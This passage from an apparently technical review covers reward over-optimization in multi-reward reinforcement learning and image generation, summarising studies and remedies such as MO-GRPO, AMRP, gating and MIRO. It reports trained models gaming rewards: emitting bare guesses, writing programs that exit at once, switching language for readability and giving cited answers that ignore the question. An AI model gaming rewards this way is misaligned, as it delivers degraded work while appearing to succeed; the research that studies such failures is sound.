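Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold the ignored attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them, or people could regularly change which attributes the proxy includes. Letting users change the weights on a fixed list of attributes does neither.

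### Rare but very large errors

The Gaussian example also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a model that selects responses whose score, the sum of quality and independent error, exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back to that of an ordinary response. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

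A KL penalty does not solve the problem. The paper proves that when the score has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence by producing extremely overrated responses very rarely, while nearly all its other responses are ordinary.

Separate targets can limit the effect of a rare, large error in one reward model. Suppose all three scores have an error variance of 0.25, but the third reward model also mistakenly adds 9 points to 1 per cent of responses. Among responses with a total score of 9, about 99.8 per cent have this bonus, and expected quality is almost zero. Requesting a score of 3 from each model excludes nearly all of them, because a response with the bonus would need a third score of −6 before the bonus was added. Total expected quality is then 7.2.

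The protection is weaker if the mistake is about as large as the target. With a bonus of 3 points instead of 9, about 27 per cent of the responses that meet the request get their third score because of the mistake. The mistake does not affect the first two qualities.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found one that scored 2.2, but the Llama model would almost never write it. A model trained to produce it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would be only 0.02 higher. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

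Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make quality fall, yet the gold scores reported by Gao and colleagues did fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, but it makes errors on responses whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average, and only on those. These errors have a variance of 4. Almost every response with a very high score is then an ordinary one that the proxy overrated, so expected quality levels off at no more than 1, however high the requested score. Requesting other attributes as well does not correct this, because high scores from this proxy still come from ordinary responses.

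## How the easiest reward takes over when rewards are combined

The scores in the Gaussian example differed in how noisy they were, but scores also differ in how easy they are to raise, and this can ruin training even when every score is accurate. Two papers from autumn 2026 show this in language models trained by reinforcement learning on the sum of several rewards. The total reward rose while the models got worse at their main task, because gains on an easier reward, the weakest attribute in this case, more than made up for the loss.

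### Learning from a group of responses

Both papers rely mainly on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model write a group of n responses to each prompt, typically eight, and compares each one with the group's average. Response i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

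Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and calculate the advantage from the total.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose that seven of eight responses earn 0 and the eighth earns 0.1 for being short. The eighth response's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1 for being correct. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

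### A collapse within five steps

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. A response could earn one point each for a correct final answer, for the right format (a reasoning block followed by an answer block) and for staying within a length limit, and all three rewards had the same weight. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000.

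Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards therefore rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. Responses also became far shorter than the length reward required. Keeping a response short is an easy way to finish both blocks before the limit.

Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, and stress that it can happen even when each reward is sensible. It starts with objective compression, in which a correct answer in the wrong format scores the same as a wrong answer in the right format. The easier pattern then displaces the harder one. Once most responses are short, correctly formatted and wrong, fewer groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. If all problems were equally hard, 9 per cent of groups of eight would have no correct answer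 at step 35's accuracy, and 47 per cent at step 40's. The real shares must be higher, because correct answers cluster on the easier problems.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three sets of competition-style problems. The methods in the last three rows change the weights during training. Two are versions of an earlier method, DRBO, and the third is adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which Yuan and colleagues propose.

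| Training with GRPO | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Mean accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 78.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DRBO, favouring rising scores | 81.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

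The model trained with fixed weights solved a third fewer problems than the untrained model, while the one trained with AMRP solved more. Yet the fixed-weight model has the highest average across the three rewards, at 75, compared with 67 for AMRP and 46 before training.

Fixed weights don't always do such damage. They raised the mean accuracy of DeepSeek-Math 7B, a weaker model, from 8.5 to 15.9, while AMRP raised it to 18.6. On ELI5, where the model had to answer questions from supplied passages with citations, the easiest reward did take over. Fixed weights raised the citation score of Llama-3.1 8B from 39 to 72 but lowered its correctness from 22 to 15. In one such answer, reported by Yuan and colleagues, the passages named Rob Davies as the answer, but the response was a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never mentioned him.

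The third setting, the closest to SteerLM, used HelpSteer2 prompts and a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With Qwen3-4B, fixed weights raised the average of the three scores from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP raised it only slightly more, to 79.5. The scores were highly correlated, so none could rise far at the expense of the others. But the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so an error common to all three would have gone unnoticed.

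### Why the easy reward wins

Li and colleagues, in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a takeover is inevitable under certain assumptions. Their mathematical model has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward stands for the main task, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward for something desirable but secondary, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

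- The null action earns nothing.
- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward. It also earns the primary reward with probability η.
- The intended action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably a serious attempt at the task succeeds. The theorem covers any way of combining the rewards in which swapping them leaves the result unchanged, earning one counts for more than earning none, and earning both counts for at least as much as earning one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of the easy action under GRPO tends to 1, whatever the initial probabilities were. The proof uses the average update at each step and leaves out random variation between groups.

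Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, with the rewards simply added. The easy action earns 1 for brevity and on average 0.1 for correctness, 1.10 in all. The intended action is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and brief with probability 0.1, which makes 1.01. The sum therefore favours an action that is right a tenth of the time over one that is right nine times out of ten. For a plain sum, the easy action's lead is always

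(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

which is 0.09 in this case. It disappears only if the intended action never fails or if both actions always earn both rewards.

Li and colleagues computed how training would proceed from a policy that chose the intended action 45 per cent of the time and the easy one 5 per cent. At first the policy chose the intended action more often, because it earned more reward than doing nothing. Then the easy action displaced it, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates. If the true value of a response is 90 per cent correctness and 10 per cent brevity, the average value first rises and then falls towards 0.19, whereas always choosing the intended action would give 0.83. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall, but here neither reward contains any error.

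Whether the outcome is a failure depends on what people want. If brevity were worth as much as correctness, the easy action would be the right choice, and the theorem would describe successful training. The model also leaves out much of what training is meant to achieve, since the success rate ρ never improves and no action reliably earns both rewards. A style of answer that was correct and brief 60 per cent of the time, and neither otherwise, would earn 1.2 on average, more than either action. The takeover can also be slow. In one case that Li and colleagues computed, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, it took a million updates.

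Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight seems the obvious cure. With weights w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one, the intended action has the higher expected reward when

w_A / w_P < ρ

A weight that is safe on problems the model usually solves is therefore too large for problems it rarely solves. The GRPO side effect described above makes this worse. On a hard problem, many groups have no correct response, and in those groups a short response gets the same advantage however small the weight on brevity. With incompatible rewards (η = 0) and ρ at 0.2 or lower, Li and colleagues found that even an auxiliary weight one thousandth the size of the primary weight led to the easy action.

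### Short answers and wrong answers

The experiments used Qwen3 models and hard mathematics problems, with a second reward for any response under 200 tokens. Another test instead rewarded negative final answers, which imitates a flawed grader because only about 5 per cent of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of new problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

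| Training reward | Pass@4, brevity test | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short | Pass@4, negative-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 | 0.040 |
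| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 | 0.021 |
| Gating (TAG) | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The untrained model probably scored so low because the test allowed only 512 tokens and its responses averaged 497. The models that averaged 9 tokens no longer worked through the problems. When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, which is 4, a smaller Qwen3 model trained on the plain sum wrote only "1" in the answer template.

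In the brevity test, after training on the plain sum, the model gave only short responses, and 21 per cent were correct, for an average total of 1.21. The gated model's responses were short 71 per cent of the time and correct 44 per cent of the time, for a total of 1.14. Guessing therefore scores slightly higher under the plain sum, and a better training algorithm would not have changed that.

Training on the lower of the two rewards failed for a different reason. This rule rewards only responses that are both correct and short, and the gated model scored higher on it (0.332) than the model trained on it (0.205). A better policy therefore existed, but reinforcement learning converged on guessing before finding it.

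Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where the primary reward required a program to pass every test. When the second reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed, pass@4 fell from 0.459 to 0.108 for Qwen3-4B and to zero for the 1.7B version. The models had learned to write programs that exit immediately. With the negative-answer reward, a 30B model stayed within 2 per cent of the performance of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 6 per cent of that performance. Good results partway through training are therefore weak evidence that a combination of rewards is stable.

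These runs had no KL penalty, unlike standard RLHF. Li and colleagues tried adding one to the plain sum at two strengths. The weaker penalty (β = 0.01) did not prevent the collapse, and the stronger one (β = 1) prevented the model from learning. A value in between might do better.

### Stopping each reward at a threshold

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) proposed a method that stops rewarding a score past the point where it no longer tracks quality. The paper used several rule-based rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and explains how to find the threshold. To find it, the researchers train models to maximize the reward with no KL penalty, compare the reward with a gold model's score during training, and note the reward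 at which the two diverge. They repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value.

Training then raises the reward to its threshold θ while keeping the model near its starting point. A multiplier ν on the reward usually does this, with an update such as

ν ← max(0, ν + a · (θ − average reward))

where a is a small step size. The multiplier grows while the reward is below the threshold and shrinks once the reward is above it. At zero, the model has no further incentive to raise that score.

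A threshold measured for one reward alone can be wrong for a combination, because correlated rewards move together. Suppose a helpfulness score favours long answers and real quality peaks at 300 words. A model trained on helpfulness alone reaches 300 words at a score of 5, so 5 becomes the threshold. If developers add a reward for thoroughness that also favours length, the model lengthens its answers sooner than it improves their content. It may then reach 300 words at a helpfulness score of 4, and its answers will be too long by the time it scores 5. A reward for brevity would have the opposite effect, making a threshold of 5 needlessly low. Developers therefore need to find thresholds with all the rewards in place, which takes many more gold evaluations.

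Li and colleagues tested a version of the constraint that required at least half of the responses to be short. Once the share of short responses passed one half, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The Qwen models never recovered, because by then nearly all their responses were bare guesses, and GRPO cannot reinforce a worked solution if no response in the group contains one.

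Two Llama models performed better under the same constraint in the brevity test. Their accuracy stayed above 0.6, compared with 0.77 for correctness alone and 0.63 to 0.66 for gating. Unlike the original proposal, the test constrained only the auxiliary reward, at a level that nobody had identified as the point where quality peaks, and used no KL penalty. It therefore supports the claim that an easy reward can do lasting damage before its threshold takes effect more than the claim that carefully measured thresholds fail.

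### Putting the rewards on one scale

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, attribute the takeover to differences in variance. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

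Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − meanₖ) / sdₖ

Here rᵢₖ is response i's score on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are of the group's scores on reward k. Both correlations are now 0.71.

The main test was machine translation, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to answer in English, which got an almost perfect readability score. GPT-4o-mini, used as a held-out judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in some other language rose from 15 to 69 per cent with GRPO and fell to 6 per cent with MO-GRPO.

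Repairing the flawed score worked about as well as normalizing it. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, GRPO's win rate rose from 33 to 72 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74 per cent with the same penalty. In a third task, a reward model that tends to score long answers higher was combined with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, so it kept one reward from taking over in this task largely by not changing the model much.

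*GDPO* (2026) also standardizes each reward separately, to preserve distinctions that GRPO erases. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 1 whether it earned one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO gives it a summed advantage of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. According to the formulas in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow as developers add rewards. In a test where models learned to call software tools, GDPO converged to better scores than GRPO on both format and correctness.

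The 2026 results conflict on how much this helps. With fixed equal weights, Yuan and colleagues obtained a mean accuracy of 52.5 with GDPO, above GRPO's 37.5 but below the untrained model's 55.9. Li and colleagues found MO-GRPO no better than a plain sum in most of their tests. They did not test GDPO, and their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO. In the simplified model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ends at the easy action when η is below 0.18, and above that the result depends on the starting policy.

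Differences in the kinds of reward probably explain much of the conflict. Ichihara and colleagues combined rewards with different scales, and scaling them once before training also prevented the takeover in their tests. In Li and colleagues' experiments, both rewards were already 0 or 1, so they differed mainly in difficulty. Standardization can't correct that difference in a group with no correct answers, because correctness doesn't vary and the auxiliary reward alone determines which responses are reinforced. Yuan and colleagues' rewards were also on one scale but conflicted less, since most correct solutions fit into 2,800 tokens and far fewer fit into 200.

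Putting scores on one scale does not correct for noise, as in the Gaussian example. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weighting can be a problem when some reward models are less reliable than others.

### Weights that follow the scores

Dynamic reward weighting changes the weights while the model trains. One version of DRBO gives more weight to rewards with low scores, and the other to rewards that have recently improved. Both reduced the loss of accuracy on the mathematics test, but neither restored Qwen3-4B to the accuracy it had before training.

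AMRP combines three signals. For each reward, let μᵢ be its running average, σᵢ its standard deviation and Δᵢ the latest change in the average. Let μ̄ be the mean of the running averages over all rewards. With the settings from the mathematics test, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the priority of reward i is

uᵢ = s(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)) · (1 + σᵢ/μᵢ) · s(−5Δᵢ)

where s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is always positive and grows with z. Each weight is proportional to its priority, and the weights average 1. A reward therefore counts for more when it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

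Suppose the running averages matched those of the collapsed run at step 40, with 0.09 for accuracy and about 0.94 for each of the other rewards, and none was changing. The weights would be about 2.9 for accuracy and 0.06 for each of the others. A correct answer in the wrong format would then receive more than 20 times the reward of a wrong answer in the right format. A fixed weighting that counted accuracy twice as much as each of the other rewards reached a mean accuracy of 45.9, compared with 60.7 for AMRP.

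The main results come from single runs. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve settings of AMRP's constants, and their headline figure is the best of the twelve. Mean accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7, and two settings ended slightly below the untrained model. The comparison also lacks a model trained on accuracy alone, so it is unclear whether the format and length rewards helped at all.

AMRP gives more weight to a score that is low, erratic and slow to improve, whether that score measures something difficult or is mostly noise. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method does not validate the rewards. AMRP could therefore protect the model from the easiest reward by giving more influence to the noisiest. The citation test has a related weakness, because the automatic check that measured correctness was also the training reward. By that check, Llama's correctness on ELI5 rose from 22 to 65 with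 AMRP.

### Dropping a score or making it conditional

Developers who know that a score is flawed can leave it out. According to Li and colleagues, ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) separates length from quality in the reward model and trains the language model only on the quality part. This approach suits side effects that developers can identify in advance. In the brevity test, the equivalent is training on correctness alone, which gave the highest pass@4 but longer responses. Rubric Dropout, which drops the auxiliary reward at random in half of the groups, failed to stop the takeover in three of four mathematics tests.

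Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), keeps the auxiliary reward but pays it only when the response also earns the primary one:

R = R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0. In the earlier example, the easy action now earns 0.10 and the intended one earns 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.51. Li and colleagues prove that the intended action earns more for any positive λ if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

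In the brevity test with Qwen3-4B, gating lowered pass@4 by 5 points compared with rewarding correctness alone, but responses were 44 per cent shorter and the share that were both correct and short nearly tripled. The loss was larger for Llama-3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.63.

Gating requires choosing a primary reward, or anchor. To choose it, TAG trains the model briefly on each reward alone and measures the KL divergence per token from the starting model. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, on the theory that exploiting a reward usually means writing things the original model almost never wrote. In the mathematics tests, the auxiliary rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so correctness became the anchor every time. This method could produce the wrong anchor if every response already earned one of the rewards. GRPO would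 have nothing to learn from that reward, so the model would not move and that reward would become the anchor.

The method also assumes that one reward matters most, but it is hard to say whether helpfulness or harmlessness does. If developers treated both as pass-or-fail scores and made helpfulness conditional on harmlessness, a stock refusal would earn half of the maximum reward when λ = 1. If they did the reverse, a helpful but dangerous answer would earn half.

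### From combined rewards to conditioned models

None of these experiments gave a model a vector, so their lessons for conditioning depend on how similar the objectives are. A weight-conditioned policy maximizes a weighted sum at each setting, and at equal weights this is the plain sum up to a constant factor. When the weights add up to one, the easy action in Li and colleagues' model has the higher expected reward whenever

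w_A > ρ / (1 + ρ)

The limit on the brevity weight is 0.47 for a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time and 0.09 for one it solves 10 per cent of the time. A user who sets this weight to 0.3 could therefore get worked solutions to easy problems and guesses on hard ones. Lee and colleagues found refusals when harmlessness had most of the weight, which fits this pattern.

How much the easiest reward takes over may depend on the training algorithm. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test, PPO with fixed weights ended at a mean accuracy of 54.3, only slightly below the untrained model, so methods that use PPO may be less vulnerable than the GRPO results suggest. However, the remedies are hard to combine with user control. AMRP changes the weights during training, though it can keep a preferred ratio as a starting bias, and gating fixes in advance which reward comes first.

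A target vector specifies a value for each reward instead of a total. In reward-conditioned training, a wrong answer with the right format and length is labeled (0, 1, 1) for accuracy, format and length. The model trains on it as an example of (0, 1, 1), so the answer gets no partial credit toward (1, 1, 1). Supervised training on fixed data also avoids the feedback loop in which the easy pattern becomes more common at every step. A developer can also request a moderate value for an easy score, as *HelpSteer2* did with verbosity.

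However, joint outcomes can be rare. Only about 0.3 per cent of the untrained Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and short. A model that always met a request for both would have to diverge from the untrained model by about 5.8 nats, and it would have few examples to learn from.

Some of those examples would also be lucky guesses. Suppose 2 per cent of responses are bare guesses, of which 10 per cent are correct, and 1 per cent are short worked solutions, of which 60 per cent are correct. Guesses then make up a quarter of the responses that are both correct and short. A model that imitates these responses but cannot distinguish right guesses from wrong ones will guess on a quarter of new problems, and most of those guesses will be wrong. It will still guess less often than the models trained on the lower of the two rewards, which came to guess every time.

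That limit holds for a fixed dataset, but training in rounds on the model's own samples can restore the feedback loop. This may be why Abadal Lloret and colleagues' SteerLM-style model drifted towards harmless but useless answers.

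## A direct test in image generation: MIRO

*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on several scores protects against over-optimization better than training on one. It compares versions of the same text-to-image model on held-out measures: one trained on a vector of seven scores, seven trained on one score each, and a baseline trained on none.

### Scoring, training and sampling

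The training data were 16 million images with captions, and seven reward models scored every image:

- Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image looks, whatever its caption.
- HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward predict which images people prefer for a caption.
- JINA CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its caption.
- SciScore rates scientific accuracy.

Dufour and colleagues sorted the images by each score and divided them into bins of equal size. A target between 0 and 1 selects a bin, so it works roughly like a percentile rank. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a middling image, and 1 to an image in the top bin. Each top bin holds as many images as any other, whereas RiC's highest targets lie where there are almost no examples. Some combinations of targets can still be rare. If the seven scores were independent and each had ten bins, only one or two of the 16 million images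 would be in the top bin for all seven. Such images would be more common if the scores tended to rise together.

The model has 0.36 billion parameters and learns by flow matching. Training blends an image x with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The network v receives the blend, the caption c and the vector s of the image's own scores. It learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise, by minimizing

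E‖v(x_t, c, s) − (ε − x)‖²

The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and following its predictions backwards in small steps. MIRO trains it with reward conditioning from the start, instead of adding the conditioning during fine-tuning. Dufour and colleagues claim that the method preserves diversity because poor images stay in the data with their low scores.

At each step of generation, MIRO makes one prediction for a high target vector s⁺ and one for a low target vector s⁻, then exaggerates the difference:

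v̂ = (1 + ω) · v(x_t, c, s⁺) − ω · v(x_t, c, s⁻)

By default, every entry of s⁺ is 1 and every entry of s⁻ is 0. The guidance scale ω sets the amount of exaggeration, and the models did best at scales of about 5 to 7. According to a theorem in the paper, the resulting images follow a distribution proportional to

p(x | c, s⁺) · [p(s⁺ | x, c) / p(s⁻ | x, c)]^ω

At ω = 0 this is ordinary conditioning. At ω = 5, doubling an image's odds of having the high scores rather than the low ones multiplies the second factor by 32. As ω grows, the model concentrates on the images with the best odds. Guidance therefore removes much of the limit that a target would otherwise place on optimization.

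Guidance also lets one reward compensate for another. If the scores are independent given the image, the overall odds are the product of the odds for each reward. An image with odds of 10 on each of two rewards then has overall odds of 100, while one with odds of 1,000 and 1 has overall odds of 1,000. The second image gains more from guidance although it is unremarkable on one reward. Dufour and colleagues conclude instead that guidance favours images that do well on every reward.

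### One score against seven

The main held-out measure was GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image shows the objects, numbers, colours and positions named in the prompt. The table gives GenEval scores out of 100 and four of the training rewards.

| Model conditioned on | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.212 |
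| Aesthetic Score | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.209 |
| ImageReward | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.214 |
| HPSv2 | 56 | 5.47 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.215 |
| PickScore | 57 | 5.16 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.216 |
| JINA CLIP | 57 | 5.04 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
| VQAScore | 57 | 4.88 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.212 |
| SciScore | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.209 |
| All seven (MIRO) | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.220 |

The aesthetics-only model is a clear case of reward hacking. It has the highest aesthetic score in the table but fell 19 points below the baseline on GenEval. Its score for placing objects correctly fell from 18 to 6, and its score for counting fell from 49 to 24. Aesthetic Score is the easiest attribute here to satisfy, because a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can still score well. MIRO kept most of the aesthetic gain and scored 5 points above the baseline on GenEval.

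The other six single-reward models also beat the baseline on GenEval, with scores of 56 to 58. MIRO scored 57, which is no better, so its considerable advantage over them is on the scores it was trained to follow. It even scored slightly higher on ImageReward and PickScore than the models conditioned on those rewards alone. Several of the rewards estimate human preference, so requesting them all may average out some of their separate errors.

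The sampling method may explain part of the aesthetics-only model's failure. Image generators normally use guidance to strengthen the prompt, by contrasting predictions made with and without it. In MIRO's formula both predictions include the prompt, so guidance strengthens only the requested scores. This still favours the prompt if one of those scores is caption matching, but the aesthetics-only model has no such score. If the baseline used normal guidance, some of the 19-point gap comes from this difference in sampling. Running the aesthetics-only model at a moderate target would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of requesting an extreme score.

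### Asking for less beauty

Dufour and colleagues trained a second version of MIRO with half of the captions written by a vision-language model. With every target at 1, it scored 68 on GenEval. Lowering only the aesthetic target to 0.625 raised the score to 75. The table also shows results from generating 128 images per prompt, with every target at 1, and keeping the one with the highest score on a single reward.

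| Setting | GenEval | Position | Counting | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no scores | 57 | 30 | 44 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| All targets at 1 | 68 | 46 | 61 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
| Aesthetic target at 0.625 | 75 | 58 | 71 | 5.24 | 1.18 |
| Best of 128 by Aesthetic Score | 63 | 40 | 57 | 6.81 | 1.04 |
| Best of 128 by ImageReward | 75 | 52 | 69 | 6.28 | 1.61 |

The lower target reduced the aesthetic score by about one point, but GenEval improved in all six of its categories and ImageReward rose. HPSv2 and PickScore stayed the same to the precision reported. Setting every target to its maximum had therefore over-optimized aesthetics, even with six other scores in the vector. Selecting the most attractive of 128 images favored aesthetics further and lowered GenEval by another 5 points, while selecting by ImageReward did not lower GenEval.

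The MIRO appendices report a sweep of the aesthetic target, the kind of test Gao and colleagues had suggested. As the target rose from 0 to 1, the aesthetic score rose steadily from 3.7 to 6.3. The GenEval score also rose at first, peaked at a target of 0.625, and then fell. Dufour and colleagues suggest that a moderate aesthetic target helps by making images more structured and less noisy. Since the target works like a percentile rank, a target of 0.625 corresponds to an image only somewhat more attractive than the median.

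They chose a target of 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval score, so the score of 75 is the highest of several settings on the same benchmark used to choose between them. A fresh set of prompts would probably give a slightly lower figure. The second held-out measure, OpenAI's CLIP score of how well an image matches its prompt, peaked at a target of 0.375. The CLIP score is less independent than GenEval because a similar model supplied one of the training rewards. Both scores start to fall before the target reaches its maximum, but they peak at different targets.

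The decline could also be a genuine trade-off. GenEval checks whether an image is accurate, and some users may accept a misplaced object in exchange for a more beautiful picture. HPSv2 and PickScore, which predict human preference, both increased with the aesthetic target over the whole sweep. These increases are weak evidence because both metrics were also training rewards, and the gains between 0.625 and 1 were too small to show in the rounded scores. Human ratings of images from different points in the sweep would help settle the question.

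### Removing one score at a time

An ablation suggests that the gain on GenEval came from lowering the aesthetic target in particular, not just from making seven extreme targets easier to satisfy together. Dufour and colleagues retrained the original model, which used only real captions, leaving out a different reward each time. GenEval rose from 57 to 63 without Aesthetic Score and stayed at 57 without HPSv2. Removing any one of the other five rewards lowered it to between 51 and 55. If having fewer targets were enough to help, removing the other rewards should have helped too.

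The model without Aesthetic Score is also better evidence for multi-reward conditioning than the headline result. Its GenEval score of 63 is 5 points above the best single-reward model and 11 above the baseline. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore fell only slightly without the aesthetic reward. Aesthetic Score fell to 5.05, just below the baseline, so the six remaining rewards did not raise it.

These comparisons appear to rest on single training runs. For the full MIRO model, the appendix text gives a position score of 12, but the tables give 19. If the two figures come from different runs or evaluations, category scores can vary by several points by chance. The aesthetics-only model's 19-point drop is too large to be chance, but the differences of one or two points among the other single-reward models mean little.

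### Reinforcement learning on combined image rewards

Other researchers have combined image rewards by maximizing their sum. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on a human-preference reward (HPS) and an object detector that checks for the requested objects, separately and together. Training on HPS alone made the images oversaturated, and training on the detector alone reduced them to simple scenes centred on the objects. Training on both was steadier, but the colours remained unnatural, and Hong and colleagues conclude that combining the rewards only partly solves the problem.

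GPT-4o served as a held-out judge of realism. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the HPS reward alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and the detector reward alone lowered it to 0.517, but using both raised it to 0.570. In the 1-billion-parameter version, each reward improved realism on its own, and the two together improved it most.

All these models still produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such an artifact. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 per cent of pairs and Aesthetic Score in only 42 per cent, worse than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The best of the eight existing reward models they tested was 68 per cent accurate, counting ties as half correct. Because these reward models share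 a tendency to miss artifacts, combining them cannot reliably correct the error.

A reward that targets artifacts helped more. Hong and colleagues used about 200 images to refine an instruction for a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains artifacts. Adding that judgment to the HPS and detector rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's realism from 0.570 to 0.647, but GPT-4o's rating of its aesthetics fell from 0.676 to 0.588.

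Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used GenEval itself as a reward. Their model learned to draw the requested objects but often left out the background. When they added HPS, the scenes became richer, and the shortcuts were less severe and appeared later. The shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so they recommend stopping early. A KL penalty slowed the process, but runs that reached similar rewards had similar faults with or without it. They support these conclusions with example images and do not measure when the shortcuts began.

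GenEval is therefore a proxy that a model can exploit too. MIRO was not trained on it, so it is a much better check in that case. But a detector finds objects more easily in a plain picture, and GenEval does not reward an interesting background, so some of the improvement at the lower aesthetic target could come from plainer images.

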